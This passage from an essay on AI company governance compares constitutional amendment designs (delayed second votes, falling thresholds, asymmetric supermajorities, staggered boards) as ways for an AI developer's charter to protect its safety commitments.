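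Directors under commercial pressure might vote the same way the second time. The Norwegian and Swedish rules are stronger because voters elect a new parliament between the votes, so the members who vote the second time may hold different views. A company could copy this by requiring an annual meeting between the two votes, but the wait could then last up to a year. The 90-day version relies on publicity and on giving employees, customers and regulators time to object. Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that timing rules can reduce both hasty thinking and conflicts between representatives and the people they serve. Reducing those conflicts is the stronger reason for a wait here.

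Emergencies are harder to deal with, because a developer might need to replace a faulty test within days. A delegate to the American constitutional convention opposed a ban on paper money for a similar reason. He hated paper money, but the country might have been unable to fight its last war without it. Finland lets a larger majority shorten the delay for constitutional amendments, and a board could do the same. For example, five of nine directors might have to vote twice, with a delay between votes, while eight could act at once.

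### Thresholds that fall over time

A voting threshold that falls after a set time lets a minority delay a change but not block it for good. A Bulgarian constitutional amendment normally needs the votes of three-quarters of all members of parliament, in three ballots on three different days. If it gets between two-thirds and three-quarters, its supporters can bring it back after two to five months, and two-thirds is then enough.

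An AI developer's charter could require the approval of 80 per cent of outstanding shares to remove a safety clause in the first year after the proposal, two-thirds in the second and a majority after that. In 2021, Twitter's proposal to end its staggered board failed to reach an 80 per cent threshold, although 99 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, because only about 74.5 per cent of all shares were voted. It would have passed with a two-thirds threshold.

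Opponents of the clause could wait for the voting threshold to fall, so on its own a falling threshold does little more than delay them, as intended. Rogers and Bisarya, writing about constitutions, recommend letting the opposition constrain a majority without giving it a veto. Anyone who thinks a particular commitment should survive a determined majority indefinitely needs a fixed threshold instead, and has to accept the risk that the commitment becomes too hard to change.

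Fixed thresholds also tend to become harder to meet as the number of voters grows, according to *Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden, 2009). Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a change that needs two-thirds of the vote. Nine voters will approve it about 48 per cent of the time, because support in a small group often differs from the average. With 99 voters, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. A company that goes from a few dozen private investors to many thousands of public ones may therefore make its charter harder to amend without changing the text. Anthropic's designers deliberately chose a rising threshold, rather than a fixed one, for overriding its trust.

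### Making it harder to weaken than to strengthen

According to Elster, the Romanian and Hungarian constitutions allow amendments that extend certain rights but not ones that restrict them. Similarly, Israel's parliament can pass most of its basic laws by simple majority but needs 80 of its 120 members to extend its own term, according to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*. Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, recommend keeping most provisions easy to amend and protecting only a few more strongly.

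On a board of nine, the equivalent would be seven votes to weaken a commitment and five to strengthen it. This is probably the most useful of these designs for a fast-changing technology, because it lets the company respond to new dangers.

It is hard to decide what counts as weakening a commitment. Critics could call Anthropic's switch from evaluations every three months to every six months a retreat, while the company could call it an improvement. Directors who classify their own proposals will be tempted to describe every change as neutral. The charter could give the classification to an outside evaluator and treat doubtful cases as weakening. A wrong classification would do little harm if it led only to a 90-day wait. It would do much more harm if it led to a veto, and the company might accumulate tests that nobody could remove.

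### When the protected board is hostile to safety

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks his students how Ulysses's shipmates know which Ulysses to trust (Pelc 2026, in *Ulysses Unbound*). Homer's crew could recognise the enchanted man because they had their orders and knew about the song. Shareholders and trustees may have no such clue. Whether a safety test is useful or useless, directors who want to abandon it will say that they have learned from experience.

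Staggered terms protect well-meaning and hostile boards equally. If a doubling takes four months, a hostile board's models would go through three more doublings while investors waited for the second election they needed to replace it. In the expensive-test example, the 13-month delay was worth $68 million with a well-meaning board. Suppose that with a hostile board, the same delay keeps a dangerous policy in place and costs $200 million. The staggered board then does more harm than good if the chance of a hostile board exceeds about 25 per cent.

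Protecting the commitment instead of the directors removes much of this problem. A hostile board would need seven votes to weaken the charter clause, while a later board would need five to strengthen it. In Delaware, however, shareholders could not propose the stronger clause themselves. Zeng notes in *The Calculus of Shareholders' Consent* that amendments in Britain, Germany and France do not need the board's approval.

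Elster considers the same danger with independent central banks, whose directors might turn out to be disastrously rigid, and suggests letting a supermajority of the legislature remove them. A company with a staggered board could similarly let two-thirds of the votes cast remove directors without cause, so that only a broad majority could act without waiting. But a broad majority that wanted to abandon the commitment could use the same rule, so a company whose shareholders were not all committed to safety would still need the separate charter clause.
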